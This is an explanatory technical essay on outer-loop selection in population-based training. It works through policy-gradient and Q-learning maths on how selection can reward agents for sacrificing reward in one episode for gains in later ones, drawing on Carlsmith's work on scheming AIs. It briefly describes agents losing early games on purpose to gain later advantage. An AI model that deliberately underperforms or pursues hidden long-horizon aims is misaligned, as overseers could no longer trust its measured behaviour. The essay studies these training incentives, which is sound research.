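# Outer-loop selection in AI training and the pressure to optimise across episodes

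## What are episodes, inner loops, outer loops and population-based training?

Outer-loop selection is a way of training AI systems in which a program trains several of them side by side and, from time to time, replaces the ones that score badly with copies of the ones that score well. Between these replacements, ordinary training adjusts each system in many small steps. In the standard terms, used in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), the ordinary training is the inner loop, and the slower process that learns from its results is the outer loop. The number of inner-loop steps between two consecutive outer-loop steps is the interval, written here as T.

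The best-known method of this kind is population-based training (PBT), which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). Xu, Petrenko and colleagues note in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) that PBT has since helped produce agents that play the video games Quake III at human level and StarCraft II at grandmaster level.

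The two loops can favour different behaviour. An inner loop may adjust an agent after each game using only that game's result, while the outer loop evaluates only how well the agent plays many games later. If an agent's behaviour in an early game affects its later scores, the outer loop can take that effect into account, but the inner loop can't.

### The basic terms

Most work on this problem uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The agent is the program that makes the choices, and the environment is everything outside it. At each time step, the agent receives some information about the state of the environment and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans. It gets +1 for every can and −3 whenever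 its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it.

The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as a function that takes the agent's internal state and gives back an action. In the systems at issue here the policy is a neural network, and what the network does depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. A policy gradient method estimates, from the rewards that the agent has collected, which small change to the weights would raise the expected total reward, makes that change, and starts again. (Strictly this climbs a slope, but people speak loosely of gradient descent for all such methods.)

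When an agent's interaction with its environment breaks naturally into pieces, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze, each piece is an episode. An episode runs from a starting state to an end state, and then the environment resets. The textbook definition assumes that the next episode "begins independently of how the previous one ended".

Designers often give later rewards less weight than immediate ones. The discount factor, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much less. With a factor of 0.95, a reward one step away counts for 95% of its value, and a reward 14 steps away counts for about half. Jaderberg and colleagues used factors of 0.95 and 0.99 in the two parts of one of their agents. With a factor of 0.99, a reward counts for half its value when it is about 69 steps away. With a factor of 0, only the current step's reward counts.

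Hyperparameters are the settings that govern how a model learns. The usual example is the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the weights. In standard practice, researchers choose the hyperparameters before training begins, and gradient descent does not adjust them. Bad choices can make training fail, and the best values may change during training. PBT was a response to these problems.

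### How population-based training works

Before PBT, researchers looked for good hyperparameters either by training many models in parallel and keeping the best, or by training them one after another and learning from each. PBT searches within a single parallel run.

1. Start a population of agents with different random weights and hyperparameters, and train each one separately by gradient descent.
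2. Measure each agent's performance at intervals. This score is its fitness.
3. Once an agent has trained for long enough since its last change, compare it with the others. If it is doing badly, overwrite its weights and its hyperparameters with those of a better agent. Jaderberg and colleagues call this step "exploit".
4. Change the copied hyperparameters at random, a step they call "explore".
5. Go back to gradient descent from the copied weights, and repeat until training ends. The output is the agent with the highest fitness.

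In the 2017 reinforcement-learning experiments, populations had between 10 and 80 agents, and each agent trained for one to ten million steps between comparisons. Fitness was the agent's reward over its last ten episodes. Jaderberg and colleagues tried two copying rules, one of which has become the common one. It ranks the whole population and replaces the weights and hyperparameters of each agent in the bottom 20% with those of an agent drawn at random from the top 20%. In a population of 40, the worst eight agents copy from the best eight, and the other 24 continue training unchanged. The random change then either multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2 or draws a new value for it.

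The 20% figure is a convention. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) replaces the bottom quarter with altered copies of the top quarter. The mathematical model in Borghi, Im and Pareschi's *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) has no cut-off. An agent's chance of being copied is proportional to the exponential of its fitness, so an agent one point ahead of another is about 2.7 times as likely to be copied. The version that Krueger and colleagues describe alters every learner's hyperparameters after each round of copying, whereas the original alters only those of the replaced learners. These variations change how strongly the outer loop selects, but not the basic pattern.

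Fitness need not be the quantity that the inner loop improves. Jaderberg and colleagues ask only that the two "ought to be correlated". They see the freedom to choose fitness separately as an advantage of the method, because designers often want something, such as good translations, that gradient descent cannot optimise directly. Xu and colleagues make the same distinction for language models, using reward to score a single response and fitness to compare whole saved versions of the model.

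A toy problem in the 2017 paper illustrates the effect of this freedom. Two numbers both start at 0.9, and the true score is 1.2 minus the sum of their squares, so the best score is 1.2, when both are zero. Two workers try to raise the score, but neither can follow its slope directly. One has an inner objective that involves only the first number, and the other has one that involves only the second. If they train separately, each worker brings its own number down to zero, leaves the other at 0.9, and ends with a score of about 0.4. If the weaker worker instead copies the better one every four steps and then randomly shifts its direction a little, the pair reaches the optimum. Jaderberg and colleagues found that most of the gain came from the copying and only a little from the random changes. Selection therefore produced a solution that neither worker's initial inner objective would have reached,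 which in this example is what the designers wanted.

It could do so because PBT copies weights as well as settings. If the outer loop could copy only hyperparameters, it could affect behaviour only indirectly, by changing how each agent learns. Copying the weights copies the whole policy, whatever produced it. Krueger and colleagues identify this as one of two features that give PBT's outer loop more control than most comparable methods have. The other is that the outer loop acts many times in one training run. Copying weights also spreads behaviour found by luck. Jaderberg and colleagues report that when an agent happens to explore its surroundings well, its weights are soon copied to the rest. They drew the family trees of two populations, one trained on an Atari game and one on generating images, and in each, every agent remaining at the end descended from a single initial agent.

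They also tested copying weights and copying hyperparameters separately, with 20 agents on four levels of a 3D game environment. Copying weights alone scored higher than copying hyperparameters alone on three of the four levels, and the full method beat copying hyperparameters alone on all four. But copying weights alone beat ordinary training, which involves no copying, on only two. The experiment covered only four levels and compared final performance, so we can learn little from it about which behaviours selection favours. The results are still some evidence that PBT does more than tune hyperparameters.

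PBT makes no random changes to the weights, so its outer loop can only select behaviours that the starting weights and the inner loop have already produced in some agent. The outer loop is also short-sighted. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes PBT as greedy. Networks trained with PBT can end up worse than networks trained on a good hand-made schedule, which keeps the learning rate high for much of the training and lowers it late. An agent that does badly at the next comparison may be replaced. Selection can therefore favour plans that extend beyond a single game, but an agent whose plan improves its results only after several comparisons has to survive all of them first.

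### Two meanings of "episode"

The word "episode" tends to obscure how far ahead training as a whole encourages an agent to look. Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"*, part of a longer report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, distinguishes two meanings. The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit, such as one game of chess or one conversation with a user, that designers have chosen to call an episode and after which they give reward. The incentivized episode is the span over which training directly pressures an agent to care about the consequences of its actions. Training does not penalise an agent for ignoring what happens after that span.

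Suppose a bakery pays its assistants a bonus each evening based on that day's sales. Everyone there would call the day the natural unit. An assistant who spends the morning handing out free samples sells less that day and loses some of the bonus, even if the samples bring in customers the next week. Now suppose the owner also renews contracts at the end of each month, and keeps the assistants who sold most in the last week. The evening bonus is the same, but an assistant who handed out samples early in the month may be the one who keeps the job. The owner's rules now reward sales over a longer span, even though people still call the day the unit.

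Calling a game an episode is likewise a choice of words, and it does not determine which consequences affect the updates and the copying. Carlsmith grants that the unit designers call an episode often matches the incentivized episode, because designers tend to pick a unit at which the environment resets, or one whose actions have no obvious way of affecting later units. But whether the two match in a given case depends on the details of the training process. The length of training sometimes sets an upper limit on the incentivized episode. In Carlsmith's example, training that runs from 1 January to 1 July cannot directly punish an agent for neglecting consequences more than six months away. The incentivized episode may still be far shorter than six months, and finding its length takes analysis or experiment.

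Carlsmith explains the incentivized episode mostly through gradients, that is, through the consequences that the inner loop's updates respond to. But he also lists outer loops among the things that can create incentives across intuitive episodes, so "training" has to include selection. The incentivized episode describes what training directly pushes for, and an agent may acquire longer-range aims without any such push. For example, an agent trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes might in principle end up with the aim of collecting coins for all time, because that aim scored just as well in the ten minutes.

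### Giving up reward now for reward later

Cross-episode optimisation is behaviour that accepts less reward in one intuitive episode to gain more in a later one. In Carlsmith's example, each day counts as an episode, and the agent either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. Over ten days, an agent that always takes earns 10 points, while one that always gives earns 90, because it gets nothing on the first day and 10 on each of the other nine. Yet on any single day, whatever happened the day before, taking earns one point more than giving.

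Such a trade is possible only if there is carry-over, meaning that an episode leaves behind something that changes reward in a later one. This may be the state of the world (as with the points handed forward here), the agent's memory, its weights after an update, or habits that other players have picked up from playing against it. Resetting the game board does not remove carry-over if the other players remember earlier episodes. Carry-over breaks the textbook assumption that each episode begins independently of the last.

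Making a learner myopic may not rule out these trades. A myopic learner's updates are meant to count only the reward of the present step or episode, for example because its discount factor is 0. But the discount factor belongs to the inner loop and does not limit what an outer loop measures. Krueger and colleagues tested myopic learners in a game that each one plays against its own past self.

Their game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all do so. Each of two players chooses whether to give up 1 point so that the other receives 3. A player is always 1 point better off refusing, whatever the other does, but both end with 2 if both give and 0 if both refuse. In an ordinary social dilemma, a sacrifice benefits someone else, but in cross-episode optimisation it benefits the same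 agent at a later time, or a copy that has inherited its weights. The inner loop scores each episode as it comes, so it punishes the sacrifice when it is made. An outer loop that scores only the later time counts just the benefit, which raises the question of whether selection can reward a sacrifice that the inner loop punishes.

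## Does gradient descent alone reward giving up reward for a later episode?

An outer loop is to blame for cross-episode optimisation only if gradient descent would not have produced it anyway. The dilemma that Krueger and colleagues had each learner play against its own past self tests this in a very simple case. In each round the agent either cooperates or defects. Each round counts as one intuitive episode, and the reward for a round is

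r = s − ½c − ½

Here s is 1 if the agent cooperated in the previous round and 0 if it defected, and c is 1 if it cooperates now and 0 if it defects now. That gives four possible rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last round** | −½ | −1 |
| **Cooperated last round** | ½ | 0 |

In either row, defecting earns ½ more in the current round, but cooperating adds 1 to the next round's reward. An agent that cooperates with probability p averages (p − 1)/2 per round in the long run, so its average rises steadily from −½ if it always defects to 0 if it always cooperates.

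The agent cannot see its previous move. Its whole policy is one number, θ, which an S-shaped function converts into a probability of defecting. θ starts at a random value, which in 95% of cases gives the agent between a 12% and an 88% chance of cooperating. The inner loop is REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, with a discount factor of 0. Since the learner is meant to be myopic, Krueger and colleagues treat defection as the correct result. A learner fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

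### The argument that training must reward the trade

Carlsmith describes a tempting argument that such a learner will end up cooperating. Designers may say that they train an agent for reward within each episode, but its actions also affect its reward in later episodes, and training continues through all of them. A habit of giving up a little reward now for much more later seems bound to grow stronger, because an agent with that habit keeps starting in high-reward episodes. In the dilemma, an agent that often cooperates will often inherit the extra point. Training then strengthens whatever the agent does in those high-reward rounds, which is mostly to cooperate.

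Carlsmith thinks the argument fails for at least some algorithms, and that pressure limited to a single episode may well be the default. He calls his understanding of the reason hazy and bases it on conversations with people who know more about reinforcement learning. For policy gradients, a short calculation shows where the argument goes wrong.

### Why the inherited reward cancels out

After each round, REINFORCE changes θ by the product of the learning rate, the reward and the score. The score is the derivative, with respect to θ, of the log-probability of the agent's action. Its sign gives the direction in which θ must move to make that action more likely, and its size indicates how sensitive the action's probability is to θ. In the dilemma, raising θ makes defection more likely. If p is the current probability of cooperating, the score is p when the agent defects and −(1 − p) when it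 cooperates.

Common actions therefore have small scores and rare ones have large scores. An agent with p = 0.9 cooperates in nine rounds out of ten, scoring −0.1 each time, and defects in one, scoring 0.9, so the scores cancel out. For any p, the average score is (1 − p) × p − p × (1 − p) = 0. The average is also zero for every other policy with adjustable probabilities, because the action probabilities must add up to 1.

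Now fix the policy and the inherited state s, and average the reward times the score over the agent's possible moves. The agent chooses its move by a fresh random draw from its policy, so once the policy is fixed, the draw doesn't depend on s. The reward splits into a part that the present move cannot affect, s − ½, and the cost of cooperating, −½c:

- average of (s − ½) × score = (s − ½) × 0 = 0
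- average of −½c × score = −½ × p × −(1 − p) = ½p(1 − p)

Only the second line is left. It is positive whenever p lies strictly between 0 and 1, so on average θ rises and the agent becomes more likely to defect, whether or not it cooperated in the previous round.

A cooperative agent often gets high reward while cooperating. But the point it inherits from the previous round also reinforces its rare defections, and each defection changes θ much more than each act of cooperation does. The update also credits that point to the current move, although cooperation in the previous round earned it. The update for the previous round has already happened, using only that round's reward. Carlsmith writes that the algorithm does not update towards "whatever policy led me to this episode", and compares this to causal decision theory, which evaluates an act only by what the act itself causes.

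In this dilemma, the myopic update is the exact reverse of the one that would raise long-run reward. The long-run average reward is (p − 1)/2, and its slope with respect to θ is −½p(1 − p), which is the same size as the average REINFORCE update but has the opposite sign.

The cancellation is an instance of a standard result. Murphy gives the proof that the expected policy gradient does not change when a quantity that depends on the state, but not on the action, is subtracted from the reward. Practitioners subtract such a quantity, called a baseline, to make the updates less noisy. The inherited point is mathematically a baseline, except that the environment adds it. The proof still holds when the policy depends on the state, so showing the agent its last move would not change the result. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, express the gradient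 as the covariance between reward and score, which measures how far the two vary together. A reward that does not depend on the agent's present action has no covariance with that action's score.

The experiment agrees with the calculation. Krueger and colleagues report that plain learners almost always passed the test, whereas adding PBT often produced cooperation.

But training may remove cooperation slowly. The average push against cooperation, before multiplying by the learning rate, is 0.125 when the agent cooperates half the time and only about 0.005 when it cooperates 99% of the time, so an agent that starts out almost always cooperating could continue for a long time. The push also comes entirely from the reward the agent gives up by cooperating. In a version of the game where cooperating doesn't reduce reward in the present round, the average update is zero, and chance decides whether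 the agent cooperates. A myopic policy gradient therefore discourages actions that help later episodes only when they reduce reward in the current one.

### Unexpectedly good episodes

Carlsmith also raises a doubt in a footnote, using his game of taking 1 point or giving 10 to the next day's agent. On a good day, when the previous agent gave, taking earns 11 and giving earns 10. On a bad day, taking earns 1 and giving earns 0. If good and bad days are equally likely, and the algorithm updates in proportion to how far the reward exceeds what the agent expected, the reward on a good day is much higher than expected. Carlsmith suspects that this could give extra reinforcement, at least early on, to policies that lead to good days.

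We can answer him with the same calculation. Suppose the agent gives half the time, so its expected reward is 5.5. The score is ½ when it takes and −½ when it gives, and a positive change makes taking more likely.

| Day and action | Reward | Reward minus expectation | Change, before the learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good day, takes | 11 | 5.5 | 2.75 |
| Good day, gives | 10 | 4.5 | −2.25 |
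| Bad day, takes | 1 | −4.5 | −2.25 |
| Bad day, gives | 0 | −5.5 | 2.75 |

The average change is 0.25 towards taking, on good and bad days alike. A good day strongly reinforces whatever the agent does on it, but the agent is as likely to take as to give, so the surprise adds noise without pushing the agent towards giving on average.

Single updates are noisy, though, and typically differ from their average by 2.5, ten times the average. If the policy hardly changes in the meantime, the accumulated push takes about 100 days to match the typical accumulated noise and 10,000 days to become ten times as large as the noise. Han and Hu show more generally that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the expected gradient but can increase the variance of the gradient estimate without limit. The more reward carries over from one episode to the next, the longer an individual learner may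 drift towards cooperation by luck.

Carlsmith's footnote gives separate expectations for the two actions, 5 for giving and 6 for taking. If the algorithm subtracted those, the reward would be 5 above the expectation on every good day and 5 below it on every bad day, whichever action the agent took. The updates would average zero, which would remove the push towards taking but would not create one towards giving. A proper baseline must not depend on the action, because subtracting a separate expectation for each action removes the push towards the one with the higher reward.

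### Where the result stops holding

The derivation assumes that each update counts only the present episode's reward, but most policy gradient methods also count later rewards. *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines* (2018) restates the standard formula, in which the algorithm multiplies each action's score by the discounted sum of the present reward and all later ones. If that sum continues into the next round of the dilemma, cooperating gives up ½ now and gains γ, the discount factor, from the next round. The average push towards defection becomes (½ − γ)p(1 − p), which turns into a push towards cooperation when γ exceeds ½. In Carlsmith's game, where cooperating gains ten times what it gives up, any γ above 0.1 is enough. With the common values of 0.95 or 0.99, ordinary gradient descent would train the agent to cooperate in both games without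 any outer loop.

In such a case the incentivized episode is simply longer than the intuitive one. The same can happen in language models, which generate text in small pieces called tokens. Han and Hu describe a typical set-up in which the model gets a single reward at the end of its response, and the update credits that reward to every token in it. Treating each token as an episode would therefore understate how far ahead training pushes the model to look. As Carlsmith understands it, the earlier stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, similarly encourages the model to do some of its processing for the benefit of later tokens as well as the next one.

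A supervisor can also base the present reward on a forecast of later consequences. If a person rewards an action today because they predict it will produce ten gold coins next week, the reward depends on the present action and does not cancel. Carlsmith leaves such forecasts out of his definition of the incentivized episode, but notes that they could train an agent to plan far ahead even when its episodes are short.

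Another assumption is that the current policy chose the actions it learns from. Han and Hu point out that this assumption often fails in language-model training, where a slightly different or older version of the model produces the responses. The usual correction multiplies each update by the probability of the response under the current policy, divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. The average weighted score is then still zero. But very large weights make training unstable, so engineers often cap them, which generally makes the average nonzero.

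Suppose the data came from an older policy that cooperated half the time, and the current policy cooperates 20% of the time. The correct weights are 0.4 for cooperation and 1.6 for defection. If the engineers cap them at 1.2, the average weighted score is −0.04, so every inherited point pushes the agent towards cooperation. On a good day in Carlsmith's game, the inherited 10 points contribute −0.4, which outweighs the 0.12 from the extra point for taking. If the current policy instead cooperates 80% of the time, the average weighted score is 0.04, and inherited points push the agent towards defection. In both cases a positive inherited reward pulls the agent back towards the older policy, whatever that policy was. This may slow a learner's move to defection, but it does not favour sacrifice in general.

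Some widely used methods avoid this problem by comparing several responses to the same prompt and subtracting the group's mean reward from each response's reward. Any inherited amount shared by the whole group then cancels exactly in every update, even with capped weights.

### Why Q-learning sometimes cooperates

Krueger and colleagues found one way for a myopic learner to cooperate without an outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action, called its Q-value, and usually picks the action with the higher one. They set the discount factor to 0 and made each Q-value the average of all the rewards the agent had received for that action so far. With an exploration rate of 0.1, the agent sometimes chose actions without using the estimates.

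In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time, and its Q-values for both actions stayed close to −0.07. In the others, it learned to defect, with Q-values of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. The runs lasted 3,000 rounds. Cooperation persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended them to 50,000, though they did not prove that it would last indefinitely.

They obtained this result only with a special starting point. They gave the agent one invented memory of defecting after a defection, which set the Q-value of defecting at −½. They also started the game as if the agent had just cooperated, so its first cooperation earned 0 instead of the −1 it would have earned after a defection. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect.

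While the policy stays fixed, each move is drawn independently, so the agent's last move doesn't help predict its current one. An agent that cooperates with probability p therefore averages a reward of p − 1 when it cooperates and p − ½ when it defects, a gap of exactly ½ in favour of defecting whatever the value of p. The runs that ended in defection nearly fit this, with a gap of 0.47.

The cooperating runs do not fit it. Their average reward of −0.07 corresponds to cooperating about 86% of the time. A fixed policy that cooperated at that rate would have Q-values of −0.14 for cooperating and 0.36 for defecting, but the Q-values in these runs were nearly equal. The policy must therefore have been changing while the averages accumulated.

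Suppose that exploring means picking at random between the two actions in one round out of ten, so that the agent makes its preferred move 95% of the time. Over 1,000 rounds, let it prefer cooperation for 900 and defection for 100. Ignoring the few rounds just after a switch, the averages would be:

| | Cooperations | Average reward | Defections | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **While preferring cooperation** | 855 | −0.05 | 45 | 0.45 |
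| **While preferring defection** | 5 | −0.95 | 95 | −0.45 |
| **All rounds together** | 860 | −0.06 | 140 | −0.16 |

Within each period, defecting gives the agent ½ more reward than cooperating, but cooperating looks better when all the rounds are pooled. This happens because most of the defections come from the period when the agent usually inherited a defection, and nearly all the cooperations come from the period when it usually inherited a cooperation. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

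This can sustain itself. While cooperating has the higher Q-value, the agent's occasional defections mostly earn ½ and raise the Q-value of defecting. Once defecting has the higher Q-value, the agent starts to defect repeatedly. The first of these defections still earns ½, but the following ones earn −½ and lower the Q-value of defecting until cooperating has the higher Q-value again. The two Q-values stay close together, as they did in the runs where the agent cooperated.

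Carlsmith suggests, in another footnote, that the Q-value of cooperating gives more weight to good episodes because a cooperating agent is in them more often. That is part of the explanation, but it works only when the record spans changes of policy. Under a fixed policy, frequent good episodes raise the Q-values of cooperating and defecting by the same amount. Krueger and colleagues say that the exploration rule makes successive actions correlated, which also holds only when the policy changes over the record. REINFORCE avoids the problem because it uses each reward once, together with the score of the policy that chose the action.

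Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give a more general account of what learners of this type can do by studying settings in which reward depends on the agent's policy as well as its action. Their main example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a second, open one. In their version, taking one box earns 10 if the predictor expected that and 0 if it did not, while taking both earns 15 if the predictor expected one box and 5 if it did not. Adding 1 to every reward in the dilemma and multiplying by 10 gives the same four numbers, with the agent's previous move in place of the predictor.

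Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's policy settles, its estimates become accurate and it ends up choosing only the actions with the highest estimates, then the final policy must be ratifiable. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is the best one available, given that policy. Constant cooperation fails this condition, because defecting under that policy gives ½ more reward. The Q-learner in the dilemma never stops exploring, so the theorem does not strictly cover it, but similar reasoning applies. If its policy stopped changing, new rounds would gradually outweigh the old ones in the averages, and the gap of ½ would reappear. Bell and colleagues also show that some learners never settle on a policy, but that how often they take each action can still converge. An agent that kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time while repeatedly switching its preference would fit that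 description.

A learner that stops exploring can get stuck in a simpler way. If it always cooperates, it never collects the rewards that would show that defecting is better. Bell and colleagues' theorem for learners that don't explore forever allows any policy that always takes the same action, including always taking one box.

All these learners compare actions, but the long-run benefit of cooperating comes from the policy as a whole. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the results of Bell and colleagues as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. PBT's outer loop already does something like this, since it scores and copies whole policies.

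## How can selection on a later round reward losing earlier ones?

Suppose a developer has 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft. An ordinary training algorithm updates every agent along the way, and the developer then keeps only the agent that does best in the final game. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, credits this example to Mark Xu and calls it a toy and unrealistic form of population-based training. He argues that if an agent could improve its hundredth game by giving up reward in earlier ones, the procedure would put at least some selection pressure on agents to do so.

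In a policy gradient, what an agent inherits from earlier rounds cancels out, because the comparison is only between the moves open to that agent in one situation. It doesn't cancel out in the developer's final choice, which compares different agents, each with an inheritance produced by its own earlier play.

We can write an agent's score in the last game as

F = k + Bx

Here k is how well the agent would have played anyway, x is 1 if it made the sacrifice in earlier games and 0 if it did not, and B is the benefit of the sacrifice. Suppose that sacrificers and non-sacrificers have the same k, and that the chance of being copied is proportional to the exponential of F, as in the model of Borghi and colleagues. Each round of copying then multiplies the ratio of sacrificers to non-sacrificers by e to the power B. If B = 1, one round raises the sacrificers' share of the population from 10% to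 about 23%. F does not include the agents' losses from the sacrifice, because those losses came in games that the developer did not score.

This kind of selection reinforces everything an agent did before the final result, whether or not it helped produce that result. One agent might throw its early games to gain some advantage. Another might lose them while trying unfamiliar openings, and play better later because of what it learned. If they finish with the same score, the developer treats them alike. Neither agent has to plan ahead or know that the last game matters. The winner's copies also inherit any habits that didn't help it win.

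### What has to be true for this to happen

Selection on a later round can reward losing earlier ones only if something carries over between rounds and benefits the agent that lost. Each game of StarCraft starts afresh, so an agent can't save up resources for the next one. But its weights persist, and so may its opponents' habits or the rating that decides whom it plays. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents on the team game Capture the Flag and matched them with players of similar skill, using ratings calculated from earlier results. Under such a scheme, an agent that loses a few games meets weaker opponents. If fitness were the share of recent games won, losing early could raise it. Using the rating itself as fitness would remove most of this advantage, because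 the losses lower the rating. An agent would gain no advantage if its losses made the game easier for the entire population, since everyone's score would rise together and the ranking would stay the same.

Agents must also differ in how readily they lose early games on purpose. If all 1,000 do this, or none do, the developer can't select for it. PBT doesn't change weights at random, so the differences have to come from the starting weights, chance during training, or the hyperparameters. The inner loop trains against this behaviour after every game in which it lowers reward, and may have removed it before anyone scores the agents.

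Selection on a later round can reward losing earlier ones only if copies inherit the tendency to do so. Copying a network's weights ensures this, but the copy may not get the benefit of its parent's earlier losses. For example, each agent might live in its own lasting world, where agents that save do better later. If a program copies a saver's weights into an agent in a different world, the copy will tend to save but won't have its parent's savings. It may score badly at the next comparison even though its parent scored well.

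Finally, the score must come after the benefit has arrived, and it must leave out enough of the cost.

### How the timing of the score decides the outcome

Suppose an agent can give up 1 point in each of games 1 to 99 to gain 20 points in game 100. The table compares agents that make this sacrifice with agents that play equally well but never make it, under three ways of scoring. The last column repeats the comparison with a gain of 200 points instead of 20.

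| What the outer loop scores | Sacrificer's lead if the gain is 20 | Sacrificer's lead if the gain is 200 |
|---|---|---|
| **Game 100 only** | +20 | +200 |
| **Total of all 100 games** | −79 | +101 |
| **Every ten games, the total since the last comparison** | −10 at each of the first nine comparisons | −10 at each of the first nine comparisons |

Scoring only the last game favours the sacrifice in both cases. If the developer scores the total instead, selection favours the sacrifice only when the later gain exceeds the earlier loss. This removes the wasteful sacrifice (−99 + 20) but keeps the profitable one (−99 + 200).

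Many designs fall between these two. In their 2017 PBT experiments, Jaderberg and colleagues scored each agent by its average reward over its last ten episodes. If a ten-game score were applied once, after game 100, it would include nine of the one-point sacrifices and the whole gain, so a sacrificer with a gain of 20 would lead by 11 points in total. The lead shrinks as the score covers more games, to 1 point with 20 games and zero with 21. With a gain of 200, the sacrificer leads however many games the score covers.

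Comparing the agents every ten games gives a different result, because the sacrificers have to get through nine comparisons before they receive any benefit. Suppose half of the 1,000 agents sacrifice, and after every ten games the worst 20% copy the best 20%. All 200 agents replaced after game 10 are sacrificers, and they all copy non-sacrificers, which leaves 300 sacrificers. After game 20 there are 100, and after game 30 there are none. The gain of 200 would not have come until game 100, so making it larger would not have saved them.

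This is why an outer loop can itself favour short-term gains, even if its fitness score has no discount factor and training runs for months. If selection is strict, the gains from a sacrifice have to make up for the loss within about one interval.

Softer selection lets some long investments through. Take the exponential rule again, let every agent be redrawn after each ten games, and score only the most recent game, so that sacrificers trail by 1 point each time. Their ratio to the others falls by a factor of about 2.7 at every comparison. After nine comparisons there is one sacrificer for roughly 8,100 others. In a population of 1,000 there would usually be none left. In a population of a million there would be about 120, and if they have also inherited the benefit, a lead of 20 points in game 100 would let their copies take over almost completely. (This ignores whatever the inner loop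 does to them in the meantime.)

Engineers sometimes soften selection for unrelated reasons. *IMPALA* (2018), a paper on large-scale reinforcement learning, allowed no copying in its PBT runs for the first 20 million frames, because very fast early adaptation reduces the variety in a population. After that, an agent compared itself with another chosen at random and copied it only if the other's score was more than 5 percentage points higher. The delay and the threshold both give an agent time to make up for an early sacrifice. If we ignore noise, a sacrifice of 3 points would never get an agent replaced under the threshold rule, while a later gain of 10 points would be enough for others to copy it.

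### How greedy population-based training is in practice

The learning rate is a natural way to test how delayed a benefit can be and still be selected for by PBT. Lowering the rate usually improves the network's score immediately, but makes the network less likely to move on from mediocre solutions and find better ones later. Keeping the rate high for a long time therefore sacrifices early scores for a chance at better ones later, as in the example, but over the course of training.

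Jaderberg and colleagues called PBT "inherently greedy" when they introduced it. They found that populations of ten or fewer tended to give more variable and sometimes poorer results, and thought this was because a greedy method needs variety to avoid getting stuck. Populations of 20 to 40 gave consistent improvements. The Capture the Flag paper also lists PBT's greediness among its limitations.

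In 2021, *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* measured the resulting loss of accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs for networks to sort into categories. PBT tuned the learning rate of 50 networks, comparing them every 2,400 steps, and cut the rate almost from the start. To test the resulting learning-rate schedules on their own, the experimenters trained a new network from scratch with the schedule from each run's best network. These new networks classified 71.7% of the test images correctly on average, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule.

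The paper's remedy, FIRE PBT, divides the population into groups. One group selects on the current score, as usual. The others select on how fast a network improves when a separate worker trains a copy of it with settings from the next group. This assumes that if two networks perform equally well under similar settings, the one that is improving faster will end up better. With 50 workers, schedules found this way reached 76.5%, practically the same as the hand-tuned schedule. FIRE PBT also learned faster than ordinary PBT and reached higher scores on two simulated robots, Ant and Humanoid, though with only three runs per method.

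*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) traces the greediness to the interval between comparisons. Its experiments trained simulated robots on five movement tasks, with 32 agents per population and seven runs per method. PBT compared the agents every million steps and tuned the learning rate and a setting that controls how much they explore. The baseline was random search, in which 32 agents started with random settings and trained separately, with no copying. Everything else was the same, so any advantage of random search must come from harm done by selection. The table gives the best agent's reward, averaged over the middle half of the seven runs.

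| Task | PBT, 50 million steps | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 1 billion steps | Random search, 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Humanoid** | 8,348 | 9,021 | 16,171 | 17,713 |
| **Hopper** | 2,542 | 2,437 | 2,519 | 2,498 |
| **Ant** | 6,820 | 6,858 | 7,900 | 9,050 |
| **HalfCheetah** | 4,914 | 4,906 | 5,143 | 5,503 |
| **Walker2D** | 3,822 | 3,309 | 3,870 | 7,005 |

At 50 million steps, PBT was ahead in three of the five tasks and nearly level in a fourth, but by a billion steps it trailed in four. The pattern is clearest in Walker2D, where PBT was 16% ahead at 50 million steps. It gained almost nothing over the next 950 million, while reward more than doubled for the agents that never copied one another. In one Humanoid run, PBT stopped improving after 340 million steps. The paper gives running on one leg as an example of a solution that traps agents in this task, because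 any agent that tries something else does much worse at first.

Two processes contribute to the stagnation. In hyperparameter collapse, agents with low learning rates win the early comparisons and their copies lower the rate further, until no agent can leave the solution it has found. In diversity collapse, repeated copying makes all the agents nearly the same, so the population has no alternative when its current approach stops improving. Either process removes agents that gave up early performance for later gains before those gains appear.

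PBT did better with longer intervals between comparisons, and most versions that compared agents every 10, 25 or 50 million steps beat random search. The best interval was 50 million steps for Humanoid and 25 million for HalfCheetah. The paper's own method runs four groups at once, with intervals of 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps, and lets successful agents move between them. After a billion steps, it had the highest reward in all five tasks, including 9,545 on Walker2D and 23,793 on Humanoid.

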